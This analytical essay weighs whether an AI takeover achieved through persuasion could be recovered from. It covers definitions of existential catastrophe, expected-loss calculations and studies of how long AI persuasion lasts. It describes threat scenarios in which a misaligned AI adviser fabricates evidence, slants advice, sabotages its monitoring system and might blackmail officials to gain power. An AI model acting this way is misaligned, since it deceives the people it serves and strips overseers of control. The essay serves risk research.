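# Whether an AI takeover won by persuasion counts as a recoverable catastrophe

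## What a recoverable catastrophe is and how persuasion could win power

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity's future, either directly or through people who serve their aims. Writers on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival, or to most of what it could still achieve) commonly list it among the gravest dangers of the coming century. They worry about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might gain power by using weapons, by breaking into the computers that run a modern state, or by persuading people. Power won by persuasion looks like the easiest kind to take back, because the population, its knowledge and its infrastructure survive. Some people conclude that humanity could recover from such a takeover, and that preventing one is therefore less urgent. Whether they are right depends partly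 on facts about AI and politics, and partly on what "recover" and "catastrophe" mean.

### An adviser that people stop checking

Suppose a government adopts an AI system as an adviser. Its forecasts prove accurate and its drafts save weeks of work, so ministers consult it daily. Journalists and voters soon rely on versions of it too. Over several years, officials appoint the people it recommends, pass the laws it drafts and give it budgets to manage. The adviser has its own aims and has tilted each of these decisions toward them, without violence or hacking, until the state in effect works for it and hardly anyone minds.

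AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast of AI development, contains a fuller version. In the ending where the United States keeps racing China, a misaligned system named Agent-5 is on course to become a trusted adviser to most senior US officials within months. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works inside the existing political order, slanting its advice and trading favours among politicians. The forecasters have Agent-5 do ordinary lobbying extremely well, and deliberately left out anything like mind control. They think the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

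An early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes the same process through the example of one politician. The AI tells the politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. A think-tank report and a flood of constituents' emails seem to support the claim, but the AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest available. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. By this stage, believing the AI is a sensible habit, and the politician has no obvious way to spot one false claim among many true ones.

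In the discussion under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader objected that politicians have always had technical advisers with agendas, and that democracies have survived them. The post's author replied that human advisers struggle to influence many decision-makers at once and leave the politician to do most of the thinking about whether they are right, while an AI would also be summarising the documents and conversations the politician sees. The reader accepted this for very capable systems but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for the temptation to defer to a more competent adviser on every strategic question. That seems psychologically right, but the distinction matters less for classifying takeovers, because deference is also a form of cooperation that people could in principle withdraw. AI systems can already persuade in the narrower sense. *Import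 AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations.

A takeover is persuasion-led when its decisive step is winning people's cooperation, cyber-led when that step is gaining control of computer systems, and weapons-led when it is the use or threat of physical force. Actual cases would probably mix these. In AI 2027, Agent-5 sabotages the system that monitors it and might blackmail an especially stubborn official. Its takeover is still persuasion-led, because its authority comes from officials who chose to grant it.

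### Catastrophes that last and catastrophes that end

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) counts a risk as existential if it could cause the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in a good way. An existential catastrophe is that extinction or destruction actually happening. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form". Lock-in is a sharp and lasting narrowing of the values or institutions that could shape the long-run future. An AI takeover won by persuasion would count as an unrecoverable dystopia if it kept people alive and never ended.

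Bostrom's closest category is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the most advanced technology feasible but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The outcome is dismally flawed if only a small part of the achievable value ever comes about, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. Whether a takeover won by persuasion is irremediable depends largely on what counts as feasible, because people might keep the physical means of switching an AI off for centuries without ever being politically able to use them.

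Ten years earlier, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had contrasted existential disasters with "endurable" ones, which people recover from or find ways to cope with. One of his examples is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. It would be extremely horrible, and it would be the end for many individuals and persecuted groups, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover. A recoverable catastrophe is much the same idea defined in terms of probability. It is a catastrophe that leaves humanity a substantial chance of regaining most of its potential. In the introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord likewise sets aside "new dark ages" because, though terrible, they would fall short of permanent destruction.

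Permanence matters so much here because the future could be so large. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, at least 10^16 people could still live lives of normal length. A tyranny that lasted a decade or even a century would be a tiny loss by comparison, but one that never ended could destroy nearly all of the future's value.

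The immediate damage a disaster does is a separate matter, and very damaging disasters are usually called "global catastrophes". *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), quotes a loose standard from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković under which 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would qualify. A severe pandemic could meet that standard and leave humanity's long-run prospects intact. In AI 2027, Agent-5's rise coincides with rapidly growing GDP and friendlier politics, so a persuasion-led takeover of this sort could be existential without being a global catastrophe.

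Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity has done well by trial and error, examining the damage after a disaster to see what needs improving, and that existential catastrophes leave no chance to apply the lesson. A recoverable catastrophe does leave that chance, but people can use it only if they notice that something went wrong.

### Dystopias that people want

Noticing may be the hard part, and Ord's classification of dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them helps show why. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry illustrates each kind.

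An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The entry borrows a toy case from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but it endures because no one can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or, on a local scale, arguably in North Korea. A desired dystopia has the support of most of the people in it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples, which include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and a world whose people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines incapable of feeling, without realising the difference.

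A desired dystopia can arrive without a spike in deaths or a crash to mark the date. Its inhabitants judge it by the very beliefs that make it a dystopia, so perhaps none of them will ever recognise it as a catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once, but the choice may already have locked in terrible long-term results. Bostrom makes a related point by imagining a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a dismally flawed future that seemed the best possible at the time.

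The trusted adviser scenario fits this description closely, at least at first. If the public later turned against the adviser while officials and police stayed loyal, the dystopia would become an enforced one. It could also become an undesired one. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that people who distrust a highly capable AI will lose out to competitors who trust it, and that pressure might keep everyone obeying a system they had all come to dislike.

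Whether a world where most people are content can be dystopian depends on one's theory of value, as the EA Forum entry acknowledges. For a classical utilitarian, even permanent comfort at the level of today's most privileged people could count as a dystopia if far better lives were possible. The persuasion case doesn't need such a demanding standard, because if the adviser chose which alternatives people heard about, their contentment is poor evidence of what they would want if they knew more.

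### Judging by the outcome or by the odds

Nobody can know at the time of a takeover whether it will be permanent, and definitions of existential catastrophe differ in how they handle this uncertainty.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes ex post definitions, which depend on what finally happens, from ex ante definitions, which depend on the odds when the event occurs. On a simple ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves applies this definition to an AI-facilitated totalitarian takeover that seems very likely to last. Observers would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if the regime turned out to be short-lived.

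Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had reached the ex ante approach through a similar case, a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They point out that Bostrom's definition does not clearly settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to deny that it is one, because the reasons for avoiding such a regime are the same as those for avoiding any existential catastrophe. But if humanity does escape, the label becomes very odd, since the loss was not permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A later event that removed the remaining chance of escape would be another existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of the expected value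 that was left. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which expected value is much higher than before.

Greaves ends up with a refined version of the same definition. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V₀ − V_C > α (V₀ − V_X),

where V₀ is the expected value of the future beforehand, V_C is its expected value if C happens, V_X is its expected value if humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct, and α is whatever counts as "a large fraction". She suggests 90% for α but finds 50% reasonable too. One of her test cases is a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow. Someone who equated potential with the best future still possible would have to say that this regime destroys almost none of it, because the best future remains open. In expected value nearly everything has gone, and Greaves takes that to be the better verdict.

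A persuasion-led takeover is harder to place, because its defenders, so to speak, claim a much larger chance of recovery than 1%. Take 30% as an illustration. Let V₀ be 100 and V_X be 0, and suppose that recovery restores the whole 100 while a lasting takeover is worth nothing. Then V_C is 30 and the takeover costs 70% of expected value. The verdict now depends on the definition:

| Definition | If people later undo the takeover | If they never do |
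|---|---|---|
| Large loss of actual value (Greaves's ex post version) | Not existential | Existential |
| Loss of over 50% of expected value | Existential, then a eucatastrophe | Existential |
| Loss of over 90% of expected value | Not existential | Not at the takeover, but later, when the chance of recovery disappears |
| At most a "remote chance of recovery" remains (Ord) | Not existential | Not at the takeover, but later, when the chance becomes remote |

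The events are the same in every column and only the definition differs, so calling such a takeover "recoverable" shows very little about how bad it is. Even under the ex post definition, the takeover has a 70% chance of turning out to be existential, and Greaves notes that preventing such events counts as reducing existential risk whichever definition one uses.

It also matters which probabilities are used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, while Greaves leans toward evidential ones, the probabilities that an observer's total evidence supports. The two differ in a case she calls *Secret lock-in*, in which a dictatorship has used advanced AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner core knows this, and a resistance movement still rationally hopes for victory within a lifetime. Almost everything is already lost by the objective probabilities, but the outlook is much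 better on the resistance's evidence. After a persuasion-led takeover, that gap could be wide, because the adviser would supply much of the evidence people used to estimate their own chances.

### From reversible to less urgent

The case for ranking persuasion lower has three steps.

1. Power that an AI wins by persuasion is easier to reverse than power it wins through cyberattack or weapons, because people, knowledge and infrastructure survive.
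2. A takeover that is easier to reverse is less bad in expectation.
3. Persuasion-led takeover therefore deserves less priority than the other routes.

The claim about expected badness follows almost directly from arithmetic. In the example above, raising the chance of recovery from 1% to 30% cuts the expected loss from 99 to 70, provided that the takeovers are otherwise alike. The conclusion about priority doesn't follow from this alone, because a milder disaster can still deserve more attention if it is more likely or easier to prevent. The claim that persuasion is easier to reverse is factual, and AI 2027 shows how it could be false. Agent-5 avoids a coup because humans could still stop one. By the end of December 2027, the population is alive and the economy is booming, but humans have probably had their last plausible chance to control their own future.

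## How reversibility enters a ranking of risks

Comparing a likely but reversible takeover with a rarer, more lasting one means including likelihood, permanence and the harm from a temporary takeover in the same calculation. Ordinary risk management takes roughly this approach. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ISO 31000 standard advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. For takeovers, the calculation also needs a term for recovery.

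### The expected loss from one route

Let P be the chance that an AI gains decisive power by a particular route. If it does, people may undo the takeover before it becomes permanent. The chance of that is R, the recovery probability, and the world then bears only the cost of a temporary takeover, c. With probability 1 − R they never undo it, and the world loses L, which for a bad enough permanent takeover is close to the whole value of the future. Averaging over the two outcomes and multiplying by the chance of takeover gives

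Expected loss = P × [(1 − R) × L + R × c].

The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| | Persuasion-led takeover | Weapons-led takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover (P) | 4% | 1% |
| Recovery probability (R) | 60% | 5% |
| Cost if people undo it (c) | 0.05L | 0.05L |
| Average loss per takeover | 0.43L | about 0.95L |
| Expected loss | 0.0172L | about 0.0095L |

The weapons-led takeover is more than twice as bad as the one won by persuasion, but persuasion is four times as likely, so its expected loss is nearly twice as large. Persuasion's expected loss, 0.04 × (1 − 0.95R), would fall below the 0.0095 for weapons only if R exceeded about 80%.

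That break-even point depends heavily on the guess that persuasion is four times as likely. The next table varies only that ratio.

| How many times likelier persuasion is than weapons | R above which persuasion ranks lower |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 95% |

Someone who thinks the two routes are equally likely needs very little evidence of reversibility to rank persuasion lower, but someone who thinks persuasion is ten times as likely would have to be nearly certain that a takeover by persuasion could be reversed. Much of the disagreement about priority may therefore be about likelihood (P), even when people argue about reversibility (R).

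Uncertainty about R is a weaker reason to rank persuasion lower than one might expect. Suppose R is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. Persuasion's expected loss is about 0.006L at 90%, which puts weapons first, and nearly 0.029L at 30%. The average is again 0.0172L, so someone who thinks there is an even chance that persuasion is almost always reversible should still rank persuasion first. The value of R depends on politics and technology and can't be derived from this arithmetic.

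The right value of c depends on which harms it covers. If it covers only the harm people suffer while the takeover lasts, 5% of L is far too high, given how long the future could be. Setting c to zero lowers the break-even point to about 76%. But c also has to cover harms that outlast the AI's power, such as worse laws or values. If these raised c to 0.2L, the break-even point would rise to 95%. At 0.25L, persuasion would rank above weapons even if people were certain to undo the takeover.

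In principle c could be as large as L. Greaves imagines a sadist who, within this century, creates and tortures more people than are expected to live from 2200 onwards. The sadist then dies, and life returns to normal. The expected loss could match that of extinction, although nothing about it is permanent. She calls the case unrealistic and suggests that one reason to include permanence in the definition of existential catastrophe might be to keep attention on realistic cases. In the trusted adviser scenario, where people live comfortably under the AI, the lasting after-effects probably make up most of c.

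### Dropping whatever is recoverable

A simpler method is to rank the risks above some threshold by probability and ignore the rest. *A critique of The Precipice*, an EA Forum post about Ord's chapter on the risk landscape, gives the usual reason for using probability alone: all existential risks have a similar downside, so the relative value of reducing them is approximately the ratio of their probabilities. The post treats this as a starting point and criticizes Ord for saying too little about how tractable each risk is.

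The method works tolerably well when it is used to sort outcomes into recoverable and permanent. In the example above, the chance of a permanent takeover by persuasion is 4% × 40%, or 1.6%, and the chance of a permanent takeover by weapons is 0.95%, so persuasion still ranks first. The method fails when someone sorts whole routes instead and drops persuasion from the list as "recoverable" because R is above a half. That discards the 1.6% chance of a permanent takeover, which is more than 60% of the total in this example, along with the takeovers that people would have undone.

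Sorting takeovers by their expected loss at the moment they happen causes a similar problem. With R at 60%, a persuasion-led takeover destroys 43% of the future's expected value, which is below the 50% threshold that Greaves allows for an existential catastrophe. With R at 50%, it destroys 52.5% and passes the threshold. If an analyst ranked only existential catastrophes, a ten-point change in R, which nobody knows well, would therefore move persuasion from off the list to the top. In the graded sum, the same change raises the expected loss from 0.0172L to 0.021L. Greaves accepts a somewhat arbitrary threshold because the concept of existential catastrophe is somewhat arbitrary too. That seems right for a definition, but such a threshold is a poor basis for an all-or-nothing decision about priority.

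### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Under Bostrom's maxipok, the best-known rule that divides outcomes into two classes, anyone trying to do good impartially should "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok does not justify dropping persuasion, because someone applying it to the example would compare the 1.6% with the 0.95% and work on persuasion first. The rule leaves out the loss from takeovers that people undo. For persuasion, that loss is 0.04 × 0.6 × 0.05L, or 0.0012L, about 7% of the route's expected loss. Leaving it out is harmless for most purposes, but would matter more if temporary takeovers had large lasting effects. Whether they could is close to the main dispute about maxipok.

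The fullest critique of the rule is *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. In a shorter version, *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures cluster into a near-worthless group and a very good group, with little in between, and that nothing people do can move the future outside those groups. If so, people can improve the long-run future only by making the good group more likely. Bostrom similarly acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad.

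*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the point precise by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Write q for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the subscript b for doing nothing special and x for taking the action. The gain from the action is

(q_x − q_b) × K_b + q_x × (K_x − K_b).

The left-hand term is the action's "existential impact". The right-hand term is its "trajectory impact", which is how much it improves futures that would have avoided catastrophe anyway. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

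The paper's example is a proposed world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The net loss is 0.04, but a follower of maxipok would still support the government.

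Like that world government, a persuasion-led takeover that people later undo could leave humanity alive with most of its prospects but some permanent damage. This damage belongs in c, and each argument for Dichotomy is in effect about how large c could be.

### Would a recovered world return to its old course?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this as the claim that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90%. On this view, people who had freed themselves from an AI adviser would eventually get back on course, whatever laws and habits it had left behind, and c would be close to zero.

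The paper's main objection to convergence is that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or arrange never to hear the arguments. The paper also considers a more economic defence of convergence. People's selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, so in a very rich future most resources could go towards doing good even if people only weakly wished to do it. But people can be wrong about what is good, and might spend those resources on endless temples to a favoured god. This objection seems especially strong after a takeover by persuasion, because the AI would have spent years influencing what people thought was good.

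Another defence of Dichotomy supposes that value has a ceiling. By common sense, a future in which a hundred billion people live free and happy lives on a healthy planet, with science advancing and very little animal suffering, already has a good part of the value of the best possible future. If most surviving civilisations get near the ceiling, a temporary takeover again does little long-term harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that the ceiling would have to sit in an awkwardly narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. There also seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad, so bad futures could differ enormously in value even if good ones didn't.

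One could also defend Dichotomy by supposing that the best use of resources is perhaps a thousand times better than nearly all the others. Any civilisation that missed it would then be near-worthless by comparison, even if it had never suffered a takeover. A temporary takeover would matter only if it changed humanity's chance of finding and choosing that best use. The paper takes no position on this supposition, but it rejects one argument for it, which starts from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost no arrangements of matter are working cars either, but that is no reason to doubt that General Motors will build one.

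Its more general objection is that different groups may end up controlling different shares of the future's resources. If some use their share well and others don't, the total value could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible. The expected-loss formula simplifies this by treating recovery as all or nothing. People might remove an AI from power in most countries but not all, or end the takeover through a settlement that left it with a permanent share of resources. If the AI kept control of half the future's value, it would be odd to call the outcome either a recovery with a small c or a permanent loss of L. Anyone estimating R should state how much humanity has to get back for the takeover to count as undone.

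Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this "persistence skepticism" and points out that it doesn't support maxipok. If even a global dictatorship fades in the end, one should maximise the chance that civilisation survives, and an AI takeover would hardly matter, since the AI would carry civilisation on. The paper also rejects the premise, and considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settled distant star systems might be able to hold them against almost any attacker. A dictatorship that looks short-lived at first can also become permanent, if the dictator uses ten years in office to obtain another twenty and then gains access to AI that entrenches the regime.

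### What defenders of the rule say

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends the rule well, objecting that maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be true or false. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb. The commenter thinks the proper test is whether it gives good answers more often than the other rules people might realistically adopt, and showing that better actions sometimes exist doesn't settle that.

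The commenter also proposes a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most possible lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave a world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If this is right, there are few mildly damaging lock-ins. A takeover that left a serious and permanent mark would usually be an existential catastrophe, even if the AI later lost power, and its probability would belong in 1 − R. The loss from a takeover that the world truly recovered from could then be small. Another commenter adds that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to lock in.

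These seem reasonable defences of maxipok as a guide to action, but the dispute makes little difference to how persuasion ranks against weapons. In the example, persuasion comes first whether c is zero or a fifth of L, and only a change in P or R would reverse the order. The critique matters more to someone who thinks R is very high. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes giving priority to any "grand challenge" in which the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If R were 100%, maxipok would give persuasion no weight, but with P at 4% and c at 0.05L, the expected loss would still be 0.2% of L, twice the proposed threshold.

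### Estimates from 2021 and later

Few estimates of the risk from AI persuasion have been published, and they measure different things. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, Beth Barnes guessed that "the persuasion problem as distinct from the alignment problem" was perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure. Because the two overlap, she added, it might be equally reasonable to say that about a quarter of existential-risk scenarios resembling alignment failure would have a significant society-wide persuasion component. She thought almost all of them would involve some deception.

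Barnes was mostly concerned with what persuasive AI might do to society before misaligned systems could plan strategically. States, companies and movements might use it to entrench their ideologies, which at worst could lead to stable authoritarianism or to isolated groups unable to cooperate. She classes an AI that uses persuasion to take power for itself as an alignment failure, so the quarter is more relevant to that risk than the tenfold figure. Even the quarter is only a rough guide, because persuasion can play a large part in a scenario without being the decisive step.

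Barnes also estimated the probability that various forms of persuasion would become technically possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning. She gave 15% to a system that about half of people would come to trust above other sources after talking to it, despite being warned that it might be lying. She gave 30% to a companion with roughly the influence of a charismatic and opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant that people allowed to filter most of their information. She described these as "very made-up numbers". They concern the order in which capabilities arrive, so a forecaster would need several more steps to turn them into a value for P.

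More recent surveys don't supply one either. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. For the category "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards. It was one of the two categories with the highest average severity. The category includes persuasion, weapons development, cyber-offence, political strategy and self-proliferation, and the harm may come from human misuse as well as from misaligned AI, so the 21.5% can't be divided into routes to takeover.

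The survey's severity scale also doesn't measure reversibility separately. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Countries have recovered from financial losses of that size many times, but a lock-in is by definition hard to reverse. Saeri and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that lock-in might rank alongside 100 million deaths. A high score on this scale therefore shows that experts expect serious harm, but reveals little about whether they expect it to last.

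In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to compare several ways persuasion might weaken human control of AI. The researchers' rankings differed widely.

### Counting recovery twice

To use an estimate correctly in the expected-loss formula, we need to know whether it already accounts for recovery. P is the chance that a takeover happens, and R is the chance that people then undo it. The chance of an existential catastrophe by the same route is therefore P × (1 − R). Someone who mistakes this smaller number for P and then discounts it for recovery counts recovery twice.

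In the running example, a forecaster who believes the figures in the table would report a 1.6% existential risk from persuasion-led takeover. Suppose an analyst enters that 1.6% as P and discounts it again because persuasion is 60% recoverable. The expected loss is then 0.016 × 0.43L, or about 0.007L, instead of 0.0172L, and weapons, at 0.0095L, rank first. They still rank first if the analyst makes the same mistake with them, because their figure only falls to about 0.009L. The error shrinks the estimates for the most reversible routes by far the most, so it doesn't cancel out when routes are compared.

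It is easy to make this mistake with Ord's well-known estimate for AI. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten, out of a total of about one in six from all sources. His definition requires permanent loss, so the one in ten already excludes takeovers that humanity recovers from. Multiplying it by Barnes's quarter gives a very rough 2.5% for existential catastrophes from AI in which persuasion plays a large part. Cutting the 2.5% to 1% because R is 60% for such cases would count reversibility twice. If R is 60%, the 2.5% implies a 6.25% chance of such a takeover, permanent or not.

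Overlapping categories cause a different kind of double counting. Barnes's figures of a tenth and a quarter should not be added together, because they come from alternative ways of dividing up the same risks. Saeri and colleagues likewise say their categories for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks overlap in practice, so adding those two percentages would count some disasters twice. A takeover that used both persuasion and hacking should appear once in a ranking of routes, under whichever step was decisive.

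It is often unclear whether a published risk figure counts takeovers that people later reverse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)", the AI industry's shorthand for personal risk estimates, as a best guess at the probability that AI causes "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario". A respondent thinking of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense would leave out reversed takeovers, while one who took "doomsday" to mean the day an AI seized power would include them. If R, the chance that a takeover is later reversed, is 60%, two people with identical beliefs about the future could give answers that differ by a factor of two and a half.

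## What experiments show about whether AI persuasion fades

The best evidence for a high recovery probability, R, is that when an AI changes people's minds in experiments, most of the change has usually faded by the time researchers check again. In other experiments, people whom a chatbot had talked into a false belief dropped it once someone corrected them. If a persuasion-led takeover rested on beliefs like these, it might start to lose support soon after the AI stopped talking to people.

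### What remains after a month

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported the largest study of AI persuasion up to then. The study tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

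A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 9 points, compared with about 6 for reading a short message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This follow-up was part of the first of three experiments. The later ones included models trained specifically to persuade, some of which were considerably more effective than their ordinary versions. The effects of these trained models may fade at a different rate.

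Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found much the same persistence in the 2024 US presidential election, where opinions are harder to move. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans rated the candidates on a 100-point scale and talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her. Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference remained more than a month later. About 16% of participants didn't return for the follow-up, and if all of them had gone back to their original views, the figure would be 25%.

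The estimate of a third is uncertain. The researchers measured how well each person's change immediately after the conversation predicted their change a month later, with a coefficient of 1 meaning no fading and 0 meaning complete fading. Their simulations suggest that this method is much better at detecting a small surviving effect than directly comparing the two groups at follow-up, but it is correlational. The direct comparison gave 26%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still about 3 percentage points likelier to say they would vote for her, but the researchers found no lasting effect on stated intention to vote for Trump.

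*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, treats the third of the effect that lasted as a reason not to dismiss these shifts as volatile. The other two-thirds matter just as much for recovery, because they faded without anyone organising a response.

### Ten months later, and against human experts

The experiments with 6,923 people that *Import AI 462* describes also have a follow-up over a much longer period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives shifts in percentage points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

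| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and in messages of human length. These limits cut the checkable claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to about 12, so much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of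 information it can deliver. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5% of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it is the best piece of evidence that AI persuasion fades. A remaining effect of 2 points could hardly keep an AI in power by itself.

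The fading seems to slow down. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The surviving 14% is far more than that, and even the low end of its margin of error is about 3%. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies with different models, but it suggests that most of the change fades quickly while a small part lasts a long time.

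These results are also less encouraging for the people who would have to argue the public out of trusting an AI, because human persuasion had a weaker initial effect and lasted no longer. Opponents with a comparable AI might do much better, since the advantage seems to come from the number of claims a persuader can make. But they would need an AI that the AI adviser had not compromised.

### Changes that do not fade

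Policy opinions drift back after AI persuasion, but some other changes last longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction persisted at a two-month follow-up. Participants named a theory they believed and gave their reasons, and the AI answered those reasons with evidence. The immediate effects were unusually large for this kind of research, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments.

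To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time in experiments with 2,193 US adults. The AI was about as persuasive when the researchers warned people that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially. The researchers suggest that humans might do equally well if they could supply comparable evidence.

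This makes recovery more likely, as long as someone has the evidence. The benefits of debunking can also carry over to new events. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people who had previously had a debunking conversation were less inclined to conspiratorial beliefs about a later assassination attempt. Their odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people were about half those of the control group.

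Smaller changes in outlook can last too. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that an AI's effect on their intellectual humility was as large after 14 days as at the start. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, a chatbot's influence on moral judgments looked nearly twice as large after two weeks as immediately afterward. Most of that growth also appeared after conversations with a neutral chatbot, so the result is weak evidence that the influence grew but better evidence that it did not vanish.

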